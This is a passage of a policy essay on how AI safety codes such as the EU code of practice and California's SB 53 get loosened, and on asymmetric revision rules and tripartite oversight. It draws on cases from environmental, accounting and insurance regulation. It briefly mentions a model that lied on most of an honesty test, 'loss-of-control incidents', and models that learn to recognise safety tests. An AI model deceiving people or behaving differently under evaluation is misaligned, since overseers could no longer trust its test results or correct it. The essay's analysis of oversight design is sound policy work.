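Drafters who knew the method could game it by adding several easy duties to offset one serious deletion, or by moving a requirement into an annex that nobody scores. Coders can limit this by tracking each original requirement wherever it is moved and scoring new duties separately. They should also read each clause together with its definitions. For example, a looser definition of "independent" would weaken the evaluation clause even if the clause's own wording stayed the same.

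Even an accurate score measures only the text, not its effect on safety. Two evaluators who don't know how to test a model may be less useful than one who does, and a stricter clause does little if the main developers refuse to sign. To estimate the effect on safety, the AI Office could track what share of known serious flaws evaluators found before release. If that share rose while the clause loosened, the drafters might have removed requirements that did little good. This measure is also biased, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found.

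The AI Office could use two methods already known in its field, blinding and reporting agreement between annotators. The EU code's glossary lists both among the ways companies can avoid biased labels when people score their models.

### What independent trackers have caught

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Outside groups now do some of the checking. The best known is the Midas Project, a non-profit whose Watchtower site tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them.

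Several of its cases involve a company interpreting an unchanged text in its own favour, which a comparison of policy texts would not catch. In August 2025 xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had done additional ones.

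In September 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In the legal framework it published in May, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the documents for three later releases, up to GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. It may have assigned the tiers internally. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their legal framework, and the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the publicity probably matters more than the fine to a company of OpenAI's size.

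Trackers that compare many companies can reveal patterns that no single changelog shows. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies and updates a report from August 2024. Repeating such comparisons could show whether the state of the art, on which the EU code relies, is declining.

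Software can monitor more pages than people can, but it is worse at judging what a change means. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service, recorded that OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback from its safety page on 24 May 2026, and rated the change low-severity. Another ConductAtlas entry for the same page and date describes the revision as a formatting or clarity change. Readers have to pay $19 a month to see every changed sentence.

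Most human trackers are critics of the companies they follow, and they may look harder for retreats than for improvements. They do report some improvements. For example, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the company's 2025 revision "clearly better", though it criticised the revision as underspecified. Blind scoring would make it easier to tell how much a tracker's opinion of the company affects their verdict on the text.

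### Frank advice and security

The main objection to all this disclosure is that companies would tell regulators less. An engineer might tell the AI Office in private that a common safeguard fails one time in five, but would say nothing if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers could read it the next day. The company might even send a lawyer to the meeting instead. The AI Office presumably had a similar concern when it promised to keep responses to drafts of the code confidential.

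Experience in the US suggests that a basic log does not drive companies away. After decades of public logging, ARTBA (2024), which represents road builders, and other industry associations said in a joint comment that their meetings with OIRA were crucial. But OIRA publishes only the basic details of each meeting and any documents the visitors submit, so this is weak evidence of how frank people would be if it published transcripts. Stricter logging could also push conversations into channels that no log covers, as happened with "informal" review.

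The AI Office could publish requests for wording changes and keep the technical evidence confidential. A company that asks to replace "must" with "reasonable efforts" reveals no trade secret. If its argument depends on secret test results, the office could publish a description of the results and state whether anyone independent had checked them.

Security is a more serious concern, because a detailed framework can show an attacker which safeguards a model lacks. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction where they can, and keep the full text for five years. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a lawyer expects companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than the reports they write for the public.

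Outsiders can't compare two versions of a text if the relevant passages are heavily redacted. A regulator with access to the full text could have two staff members score the changes to the hidden clauses and publish only the results. The public would then learn if a security requirement had become weaker in scope or timing, without attackers learning the new limit. This works only while the unredacted first version exists, and SB 53 lets a company delete the redacted parts after five years.

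## Making requirements harder to loosen than to tighten

Drafters can record every change to a code and still weaken it. An asymmetric procedure makes weakening it harder. Drafters can tighten a requirement quickly, but to loosen one they must publish evidence, get an outside review, consult for longer or win a larger majority.

In the earlier example, a requirement had a 12% chance of surviving 20 revisions if each revision had a 10% chance of deleting it and nobody restored it. If a harder deletion procedure cut the 10% to 3%, the chance of survival would rise to 54%. Making restoration easier also helps. If drafters delete a requirement with probability *a* at each revision and restore a missing one with probability *b*, it will be in force for *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of the time in the long run. That is a third of the time if *a* is 10% and *b* is 5%, but 77% if *a* is 3% and *b* is 10%.

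Making requirements harder to loosen also protects useless ones, so the case for asymmetry depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose keeping a useless test costs companies €1 million a year, and dropping a useful one costs the public €9 million. Drafters who want the lowest expected cost would drop a test only if they were more than 90% sure it was useless. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%. Even then, drafters would have a reason to check proposals to loosen tests more carefully than proposals to tighten them, because most complaints come from companies, which seldom complain that a test is too easy.

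The table shows one possible design, with illustrative figures.

| | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A stated reason | Published evidence that others can check |
| Outside review | After a year in force | Before the decision |
| Consultation | Four weeks | Twelve weeks |
| Vote | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
| Emergency change | Stays in force until a review | Lapses after six months unless confirmed |
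| Exemptions | Drafters can end one early | Each has an expiry date |
| Limit | What the law allows | A minimum floor that no revision can go below |

### The Clean Water Act's ratchet

American factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge into rivers, and must renew it at least every five years. Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, added in 1987, generally bars regulators from weakening a pollution limit when they renew a permit. The rule covers limits that officials set by professional judgement because no national standard existed, and limits designed to protect a particular river or lake. Regulators compare each limit separately, so a factory can't get a looser limit on copper by accepting a stricter one on zinc.

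The main exceptions apply when:

- the plant has changed substantially since it got the permit;
- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time;
- officials made a technical mistake or misread the law when they used their judgement to set the limit;
- events outside the company's control make a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy;
- the company installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

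Two details would be useful in AI guidance. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so an agency can't rewrite its own guidance and then cite the rewrite as a reason to relax a permit. And a company that tried and failed to meet its limit gets a new one based on the pollution control it achieved, so it gains nothing by not trying. Also, even when an exception applies, the new limit can't be weaker than the national standard then in force or cause a breach of the water quality standard.

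The effect of section 402(o) on rivers is hard to isolate because other parts of the same law were also tightening permits. A similar rule for household appliances had a clearer result. American law forbids the Department of Energy to weaken an existing efficiency standard. In January 2001, under the outgoing Clinton administration, the department raised the minimum efficiency rating of new central air conditioners from 10 to 13, starting in 2006. The Bush administration delayed the rule and then lowered the new minimum to 12. An air conditioner rated 12 uses about 8% more electricity than one rated 13 for the same cooling. Environmental groups and several states sued, and in 2004, in *NRDC v. Abraham*, a federal appeals court restored the minimum of 13.

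The case also shows how a ratchet can be abused, because an outgoing administration can bind its successor by publishing a strict rule, good or bad, just before it leaves office. Here the department had first gone through a full public rulemaking, but a guidance body that could tighten requirements in four weeks would need some protection against last-minute rules, such as the review after a year.

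### An emergency used to loosen bank accounting

Emergency procedures are usually meant to let officials respond to danger. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies in the EU and many other countries use. In October 2008 it relaxed one of its standards in an emergency.

The standard, IAS 39, required banks to report assets held for trading at fair value, roughly the current market price. When prices fell, banks had to report the losses immediately, which reduced the capital they could show their regulators. For loans they meant to keep, banks reported the amortised cost, roughly the original price adjusted for repayments and interest. They had to recognise losses on these loans only when the loans were impaired, meaning there was evidence the borrower would not repay in full. IAS 39 largely prevented banks from moving an asset out of the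 trading category after its price had fallen.

European governments wanted the same flexibility that American banks had under US rules. The European Commission threatened to remove parts of IAS 39 from EU law if the board did not act. The board's trustees let it skip public consultation, and on 13 October it published a change that let banks reclassify some assets. Until the end of October, banks could backdate these reclassifications to 1 July. The EU adopted the change on 15 October. David Tweedie, who chaired the board, later told British MPs that he had come close to resigning.

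Suppose a bank bought a security for €100, and its market price was €95 on 1 July and €80 on 30 September. Under the old rule, the bank would report a loss of €20 by the end of September. If it backdated a reclassification to 1 July, €95 would become the new starting cost, and the bank would report a loss of only €5 unless the security was impaired.

The change let Deutsche Bank report a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the third quarter of 2008 instead of a loss of about €750 million, because reclassifying assets spared it about €845 million of losses. *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39* (Fiechter, 2011) found that roughly a third of the 219 European banks it studied used the option in 2008, which let them avoid substantial losses and report significantly higher profitability and regulatory capital. *IAS 39 Reclassification Choice and Analyst Earnings Forecast Properties*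 (Lim, Lim and Lobo, 2013) found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate for banks that reclassified, but only in the first year.

The banks had a reasonable argument, because some markets had almost stopped trading and the latest price might have reflected a desperate seller more than the value of the asset. But it does not justify the backdating, which let banks choose the July price after they had seen September's. Governments also pushed for the changes at least as much as banks did, so this was political pressure in favour of an industry and not necessarily capture by it.

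The board's trustees later changed their constitution. Under the rules in force since 2010, the IASB can no longer skip public consultation completely. It can shorten a consultation below the normal minimum in exceptional circumstances, but only if 75% of the trustees (17 of 22) agree.

The board used the shorter route in 2020, when landlords were reducing rents during the COVID-19 pandemic. It proposed to spare tenants some complicated accounting for these reductions, and consulted for 14 days. The relief covered only payments due by June 2021, and the board extended it once, by a year, after another 14-day consultation. This change was much less controversial than the one in 2008, so it does not show that the new procedure would withstand a threat from the EU. But the public had a chance to object, and companies had to return to normal accounting when the relief ended. The 2008 option had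 no end date and remained until a new standard replaced IAS 39, which for most companies happened in 2018.

A short consultation offers little protection on its own. In March 2009 members of Congress told the American accounting standards board to relax its fair value rules quickly. The board published proposals within days, took comments for about two weeks, and adopted a version of the proposals the day after comments closed.

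### Expiry dates that did not end the exemption

An exemption with an expiry date ends unless its users make a case for renewal, so critics don't have to persuade officials to end it, as they would with a permanent exemption.

EU law on hazardous substances in electronics uses this method. It bans mercury, lead and several other substances, but the Commission can grant exemptions where there is no practical substitute. Most exemptions last up to five years. A company that wants one renewed must apply at least 18 months before it expires, and the old exemption stays valid until the Commission decides.

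That last provision can defeat the purpose of the expiry date. Exemptions for the mercury in common fluorescent lamps were due to expire in July 2016. The lighting industry applied for renewal in early 2015, and the Commission did not decide until December 2021. The lamps left the market during 2023, about seven years late, although LED replacements had long been widely available. Manufacturers needed some protection from the delay, since they could hardly stop production while they waited for a decision. A fairer rule would extend an exemption once, for perhaps six months, and then let it lapse.

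Expiry dates can also end protections. In June 2021 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued an emergency standard to protect health workers from COVID-19. The law gave it six months to replace the standard with a permanent one. OSHA did not finish in time and withdrew most of the standard in December, as the Omicron variant was spreading. It abandoned the permanent version in January 2025. This is a good reason not to let a temporary emergency safeguard end automatically when its review is unfinished, even though a temporary exemption should.

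The EU already has a procedure for urgent measures that could be adapted. Rules the Commission adopts this way normally apply for no more than six months. The Commission must submit them to a committee of member states within 14 days, and under the stricter version of the procedure it must repeal them if the committee votes against them. The procedure does not cover a voluntary code, but the AI Office could promise to follow similar steps.

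### The EU code's review rule

The European Commission's FAQ on the EU code commits the AI Office to reviewing the code at least every two years. The office may also update the code in response to new technology, changes in the risks, or experience with the AI Act, and "may propose a streamlined process" for doing so. Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time. None of these provisions treats a change that loosens the code differently from one that tightens it.

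The experts who drafted the safety chapter had wanted the European Commission to present an updating mechanism alongside the code. In their statement, published with the Commission's final text, they argued that reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, would let companies know when to expect changes. Independent experts would take part, but the reviews could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, "but only in very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as technology changed.

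As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly adopted such a mechanism or opened a review. Its page on the code still offers the July 2025 text. The AI Board discussed AI capabilities, incidents and national enforcement on 18 November, but the Commission's account of the meeting does not mention a review of the code. Officials may be preparing one privately. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) expect a review by 2027 at the latest and point out that no EU legislation regulates how codes of practice are developed, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion. The Commission could therefore adopt an asymmetric procedure without a new law, but it could drop the procedure just as easily. The procedure would offer more protection if changing it were at least as hard as loosening a requirement.

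Supporters of regular updates generally expect them to make the code stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft relied largely on what companies were already doing, and hoped updates would produce an "iteratively stronger code". ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Dutch AI policy group, urged a rigorous updating process for similar reasons. But the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specified that signatories would have to sign any updates, and the AI Office still plans to invite them to sign each new edition. This makes the code harder to tighten, because companies will gladly sign a weaker edition but can each refuse a stricter one. If each of 22 signatories had an independent 90% chance of signing a stricter edition, the chance that all would sign would be only about 10%.

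An emergency update also probably couldn't take effect immediately if companies have to sign it first. The AI Office could solve this by asking companies to agree, when they sign the code, that emergency safeguards will apply to them unless they withdraw. A company could still refuse, but it would have to leave the code publicly instead of quietly not signing an update.

A ratchet also protects whatever text it starts from, including its gaps. Torchio and Goodger want the next edition to restore whistleblower protection, add discrimination to the list of systemic risks, and cover copyrighted data that companies obtain by means other than web crawling. They also want the AI Office to receive interim safety reports before a model is released. Earlier drafts had addressed the first three in some form. If the AI Office adopted a ratchet based on the final text, restoring these provisions would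 count as tightening and at least qualify for the faster route.

### How one request would go through

Suppose a future edition of the code gives outside evaluators at least 20 business days to test a model before release, and three developers ask the AI Office to reduce this to 10 because automated tests have become much faster.

1. In week 1 the AI Office publishes the request, the names of the companies and the evidence they supplied. It describes confidential results in general terms.
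2. In week 2 two people who did not draft the code score the proposed wording against the current text. They agree that it requires less checking, so the request takes the slower route even though the companies called it a technical update.
3. In week 3 the AI Office checks the floor, which guarantees some outside testing for each mandatory risk. The request does not breach it.
4. From week 4 to week 12, three independent scientists examine the records of 40 past evaluations. Evaluators had found 50 serious flaws, 30 with automated tests and 20 through people trying to misuse the model. The automated tests found all 30 within 10 days, but people found six of their 20 flaws after that. The shorter period would have missed 12% of the flaws, all of them in one kind of testing.
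5. In week 13 the AI Office narrows the proposal to minor updates of existing models that need only automated tests.
6. From week 14 to week 25 anyone can comment. An evaluation company warns that developers could delay access to the model and use up most of the 10 days. The AI Office agrees to start counting only when evaluators have full access.
7. In week 26 the AI Board votes. Two-thirds of the 27 member states is 18, and 20 vote in favour.
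8. The shorter period applies for two years, then returns to 20 days unless the companies make the case again.

The companies wait six months and get part of what they asked for. If they release 12 minor updates in that time, each will have spent 10 extra business days in testing. A request to extend the period from 20 days to 30 could have taken about six weeks.

The AI Act lets the Board help assess whether a code is adequate but doesn't give it a binding vote on each change, so the Commission would have to agree to respect the result of its vote. The Commission could ask members of the AI Act's scientific panel, appointed in June 2026 in a personal capacity, to do the outside review. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control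 incidents. It is also planning work on evaluations and several of the code's mandatory risks, so it would have relevant knowledge. But the Commission has not announced a role for the panel in revising the code.

### Objections to a ratchet

The most practical objection is that a ratchet can lock in useless tests. This is a bigger problem for AI than for water pollution, because a safety test can stop working as soon as models learn to recognise it, while copper in a river stays harmful. The best reply is to let companies replace a test quickly if the new one is at least as good. The safety chapter already encourages this by saying that companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently should be recognised as advancing the state of the art. Drafters could also protect the purpose of a requirement, such as independent testing for biological risk, and leave the choice of test open.

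That reply fails when a test no longer works and nobody has a better one. Keeping the test wastes evaluators' time and may give false reassurance, but deleting it leaves a risk unexamined. An emergency suspension that lapses after six months would stop the waste and give the drafters a deadline for finding a replacement. So the objection is still valid, but good exceptions can make the delay fairly short.

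A ratchet may also deter regulators from trying strict rules. The earlier argument for easy revision was that drafters could include an uncertain test because they could remove it a year later. If removal needs a two-thirds majority, they may leave the test out, and companies will fight harder to keep it out. Drafters can avoid this by labelling a requirement as a trial and giving it an end date from the start, so that letting it end doesn't count as loosening. Companies might then do the minimum and wait. To discourage that, the AI Office could require results from every company during the trial and keep the requirement for any company that didn't supply them. The Clean Water Act's exception for companies that tried and failed is similar. This answers most of the objection, as long as drafters don't label every strict requirement a trial.

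Ratchets may protect incumbents, because newcomers have to meet requirements that established companies have already paid to meet and can help to keep in place. This objection is weak for the most advanced models. If outside testing costs €2 million and training the model costs €500 million, testing adds 0.4% to the training cost. The objection is more serious for smaller companies whose models exceed the Act's computing threshold but are not near the frontier. The code already allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, and drafters could exempt such companies from the slower route when they need relief. The exemption would have to exclude small companies that large developers own or control. A proposal to raise the threshold itself would still have to take the slower route, although the evidence for it may be strong enough for it to succeed.

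The hardest objection to answer is that making requirements harder to loosen encourages people to disguise loosening as clarification. If changing a requirement takes six months and clarifying it takes a day, companies and officials will prefer to clarify.

The rule that saved the air conditioner standard did not prevent this with showerheads. American law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. The Department of Energy had applied that limit to all of a product's nozzles together. In December 2020 it changed its definition of a showerhead so that the limit applied to each nozzle separately, which let a product with four nozzles use 10 gallons a minute. The department maintained that it had not weakened the standard, because the limit was still 2.5 gallons. The next administration restored the old definition a year later. In 2025 President Trump ordered the department to repeal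 the restored definition, and it did so without seeking public comment.

Courts have sometimes stopped attempts to loosen requirements. When the EPA replaced an air quality standard for ozone, the Clean Air Act's rule against backsliding protected the "controls" that already applied in polluted areas. The EPA argued that its permit programme for new factories was not a control, so states could relax it. In 2006 a federal appeals court disagreed. But AI guidance is much harder to challenge in court.

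The best reply is to classify a change by its effect, not its label. The AI Office would ask whether the change lets any company lawfully do less than before. If the answer was yes or unclear, the explanation would need the slower procedure, even if it appeared in an FAQ or a template. Outsiders could ask for a classification, and the office would have to publish its answer with reasons. To handle routine questions quickly, the office could give provisional answers that lapse after six months unless they go through the slower procedure.

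Even so, this objection largely stands. The office already explains the code in several ways, including the European Commission's October report on who inside a company should be responsible for risk. Most of these explanations clarify duties that are unclear, and officials would often have no agreed earlier meaning to compare them with. A ratchet would also give companies more reason to seek favourable interpretations in private. The published text could then become more stable while more of the loosening happens in conversations that outsiders cannot check, unless the office publishes the positions it takes in them.

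## Giving parties other than industry a working role

A regulator and a company will find it harder to loosen a rule quietly if someone who would object is present when they negotiate. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) call this arrangement tripartism in *Responsive Regulation*. A public interest group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with a company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

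Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the inspector, ask questions at the meeting that follows, and receive copies of the report and later letters. If the inspector failed to act on a danger, the representative could take the employer to court. Most Australian states had recently changed their laws along these lines.

### The enforcement game

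The case for tripartism starts from a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator deals with a firm whose factory emits sulphur. The firm can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade it. The regulator can be flexible about technical violations or enforce every rule strictly. The table shows how much sulphur the firm removes in a year and what it pays.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
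|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict. But if the firm evades and the regulator is strict, 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than removing 100 tons for $2 million.

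Repeated dealings can get them out of this trap. Suppose the regulator starts out flexible and responds each year to what the firm did the year before. A firm that evades once saves $1 million. If it complies the following year, while the regulator is being strict in response, it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading is therefore worthwhile only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today.

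Capture removes the threat of punishment. Suppose each side scores its outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the regulator gives a weight of *a* to the firm's score and 1 − *a* to its own. If the firm evades, strictness gives both sides a 2. Flexibility gives the regulator a 1 and the firm a 4, so the regulator values flexibility at 4*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + 3*a*. When *a* is above one third, this is more than 2 and the regulator will tolerate evasion, even if it still cares more about pollution than about the firm.

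With these scores, a weight above one third also stops the regulator from being needlessly strict with a firm that complies. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and want to keep it because it makes cooperation possible. They want to prevent only capture that protects cheating.

Outside groups make that kind of capture more expensive, because any one of them can punish the firm. Suppose unpunished evasion is worth $1 million a year and winning over one organisation costs $400,000. A firm that has to win over only the regulator gains $600,000. If two groups can also sue, the firm has to win over all three at a cost of $1.2 million, and it loses $200,000. Some activists can't be won over at any price.

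In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) call their case "purely theoretical". They designed the simple version, with one outside group, for enforcing rules that officials have already settled, and they warn that one group is too narrow a base for writing new rules. That version therefore suits interpreting the EU code better than drafting a new edition. But the group's threat in the model comes from its power to sue, and European charities can rarely challenge a decision that the Commission addressed to someone else.

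### Who watches the outside group

Companies could capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that other groups should be able to compete for its seat, and that people within each group should be able to compete to fill it. They borrow the idea from economics, where a firm with few competitors may still keep its prices low because it fears that high prices would attract a new one. A representative who gave in to a company would risk losing the seat to someone who promised not to.

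This could work even if most members paid no attention. One of the two researchers had headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which placed representatives on many government committees. Few consumers read the representatives' reports, but enough former representatives read them that the federation occasionally replaced a representative.

A group can also be too hostile. An environmental charity may lose donations if it compromises, so its leaders may prefer to fight and lose rather than accept an unexciting improvement. Scholz studied 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that poor enforcement could have caused the greater involvement, since Scholz measured involvement by complaints and workers have more to complain about when enforcement is poor.

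They think many groups are hostile because they are excluded. In the game, a group that can't tell whether the firm complied does best to demand strictness every time. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the firm complied, and 2 instead of 1 if it didn't. A group with full information can be reasonable without hurting its own interests.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the two underrate the "subtle and multifarious" ways interest groups exert influence. Frontier AI adds a practical problem, because members can judge their representative only if they see roughly what the representative sees, but nobody should send details of a developer's security to thousands of people. The group could publish its votes and objections, but members would have to take some of the reasons on trust.

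### Funded consumer representatives

American insurance regulation has tried something close to tripartism. *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (Schwarcz, 2014) distinguishes government offices that argue on the public's behalf from schemes that fund outside groups or give them seats on advisory panels. *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) reports that Schwarcz found considerable potential in several programmes and concluded that the two most successful forms could work especially well together. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter) adds that the programmes worked best when consumer representatives had a clear shared purpose, legitimacy and expertise.

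California has the more powerful scheme. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, consumer groups can challenge an insurer's proposed rates, and the insurer pays their costs if they make a "substantial contribution". *The Questionable Value of California's Rate Intervenors*, from ICLE, a think tank that wants to restrict the scheme, puts these payments at $23.3 million since 2003 for successful challenges to 177 filings, or about $131,000 per filing. Insurers can pass this cost on to customers, but a challenge that saved a million policyholders 14 cents each would cover it.

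One group came to dominate the scheme. A range of groups took part until about 2004, but from 2007 to 2012 only Consumer Watchdog, whose founder had written Proposition 103, received any money. Over the following decade, it received 87% of the $12.2 million that California awarded. Other groups were free to apply, but challenging an insurer takes lawyers and actuaries, and a group that already has them is hard to displace. Some judges harshly criticized Consumer Watchdog's work, and one called its actuarial arguments "deficient and not credible".

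A regulator that controls its critics' funding can also weaken them. In 2023 and 2024, California's insurance commissioner rejected several of Consumer Watchdog's petitions to take part, citing vague arguments and poor documentation. In November 2025 the department proposed new rules, and Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that the draft would pay groups only if the regulator adopted their positions. Under such a rule, critics who were right would still go unpaid if the regulator ignored them. A final regulation took effect in August 2026 (California Department of Insurance, *Notice of New Regulation Effective August 11, 2026*, 2026). The department said the regulation set clearer standards for participation, documentation and pay, and would also hold insurers and the department itself accountable (California Department of Insurance, 2026).

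The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write model laws, has had a cheaper scheme since 1992. The NAIC funds 23 consumer representatives to travel to its public meetings and take part. Presumably someone else has to pay for most of the research they do between meetings.

The NAIC's consumer representatives can speak, but regulators don't have to act on what they say. Birny Birnbaum, one of the best known, left after 25 years because the work no longer seemed to do much good, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role* (2024). PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported Birnbaum's complaint that the NAIC had invited no consumer organisations to a meeting on the future of state regulation. In 2024 trade groups supplied their own version of a model privacy law for regulators to work from. Peter Kochenburger, a consumer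 representative, warned in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators criticized for allowing industry wording on new privacy model* that it can be hard to depart from the direction set in a first draft, a problem Lall had also found with bank capital rules.

### Balance rules in standards bodies

Many standards bodies limit how many votes any one interest can have. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the organisations that write US standards, normally expects no single interest to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A standards body needs few resources to set such a limit, but other groups have to find people to fill the seats. In the early 1980s the Australian consumer federation could staff only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might join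 later.

A balanced committee doesn't help if another body can overrule it. In 1980 an expert panel of the US National Fire Protection Association approved plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers had broken none of the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that one of them was not immune from antitrust law for its part in this.

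The categories can also mislead, because businesses don't all want weak rules. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite cite research by Ross Cheit in which insurers and makers of safety equipment pushed for strict standards. Companies that build products on others' AI models may also want those models tested thoroughly. If a committee gave half its seats to "commercial" interests, the balance would depend heavily on which companies took them.

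### Conflict-of-interest rules for experts

The record of EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, shows how hard it is to tell whether such rules work. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 59% of EFSA's panel members had financial ties to industry in 2013 and 46% did in 2017. EFSA introduced its two-year waiting period shortly after the second count, so the share was already falling by then. The group also defined ties broadly and did not measure whether they had changed any decisions.

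Votes on American drug approvals provide more direct evidence. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the Food and Drug Administration's expert committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. The researchers found that some kinds of conflict were weakly related to how people voted, but excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed any meeting's result.

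A larger study by Genevieve Pham-Kanter, published in 2014, covered votes from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company behind a drug were more likely to support it. Members with ties to that company and its competitors showed no such bias. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that rules should be stricter for experts who depend on one company than for those who have done some work for several.

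The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, separates giving advice from making decisions. IARC can invite experts who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest to attend as specialists. These invited specialists can join the discussion, but they can't chair it, write about the cancer data or take part in the final classification.

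The arrangement has not prevented disputes. An invited specialist at IARC's 2015 review of the weedkiller glyphosate worked with an environmental group and later became a paid expert witness for people suing the manufacturer. The specialist had no vote, but the manufacturer's supporters used these ties to attack the whole review. Critics of an industry can have conflicts of interest too, and some conflicts arise only after the work is finished.

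### A critic inside the regulator

In *Regulatory Contrarians*, McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011) propose giving the job of criticizing a regulator to someone who has privileged access to it but an independent budget, staff or set of priorities. This "contrarian" would study the regulator's policies and the market, and report on what needs to change. They expect only a modest benefit. They consider existing contrarians in financial regulation too limited because ombudsmen and consumer representatives deal only with consumer matters, while investigators and research offices are restricted in their methods.

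Most of the cost of having an advocate inside the agency would be a few salaries, and the advocate could read a developer's unredacted safety report without the report being shared with a charity's members. But officials can ignore an insider more quietly than they can ignore a lawsuit. American tax law partly solves this problem. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the tax agency, can make recommendations to its head, and the agency must respond formally within three months.

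Governments can also shrink an office they find inconvenient. McDonnell and Schwarcz hoped that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, would produce stronger contrarians. The act created the Office of Financial Research to look for threats to the financial system, with its own funding and a director appointed for six years. By 2018 the Trump administration was cutting the office's staff by about a third.

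Of the four designs, funded representation has the best evidence that it can affect particular decisions, but that evidence comes mostly from case studies. The statistics on drug committees are better, and they suggest that excluding experts with conflicts of interest makes less difference than campaigners hope. The case for balance rules and contrarians depends more on reasoning than on measured results.

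### The bodies around the AI Act

The EU has created an Advisory Forum of outside interests and a Scientific Panel of experts, both of which first met in 2026. The table compares their powers under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, with those of the AI Office's technical staff.

| Body | What it may see | Role when the EU code changes | Can it force a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Forum | What the AI Office chooses to present | None guaranteed | No |
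| Scientific Panel | Company information it needs for a task, if the Commission agrees to request it | None guaranteed | No |
| AI Office technical staff | Signatories' safety frameworks and model reports, and answers to formal requests | Prepare the changes | Yes, from companies, which face fines if they don't answer |

The Act requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it appoints the Forum's members. On 16 November 2026 the members elected a co-chair for each side, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, the non-commercial co-chair, works for the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had objected when the code's drafters made discrimination an optional risk. Catarina Santos Nunes, the commercial co-chair, is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese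 analytics company whose interests may differ from those of OpenAI or Google because it does not develop frontier models.

The AI Office decides much of what the Forum discusses. It proposed topics on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents, as well as the Forum's future work. The Commission must consult the Forum when it drafts common specifications, the technical rules it can impose where suitable standards are missing. The Act does not require similar consultation for codes of practice. The AI Office could therefore change the EU code, or its interpretation of the code, without consulting the Forum, while signatories discuss that interpretation in their own taskforce.

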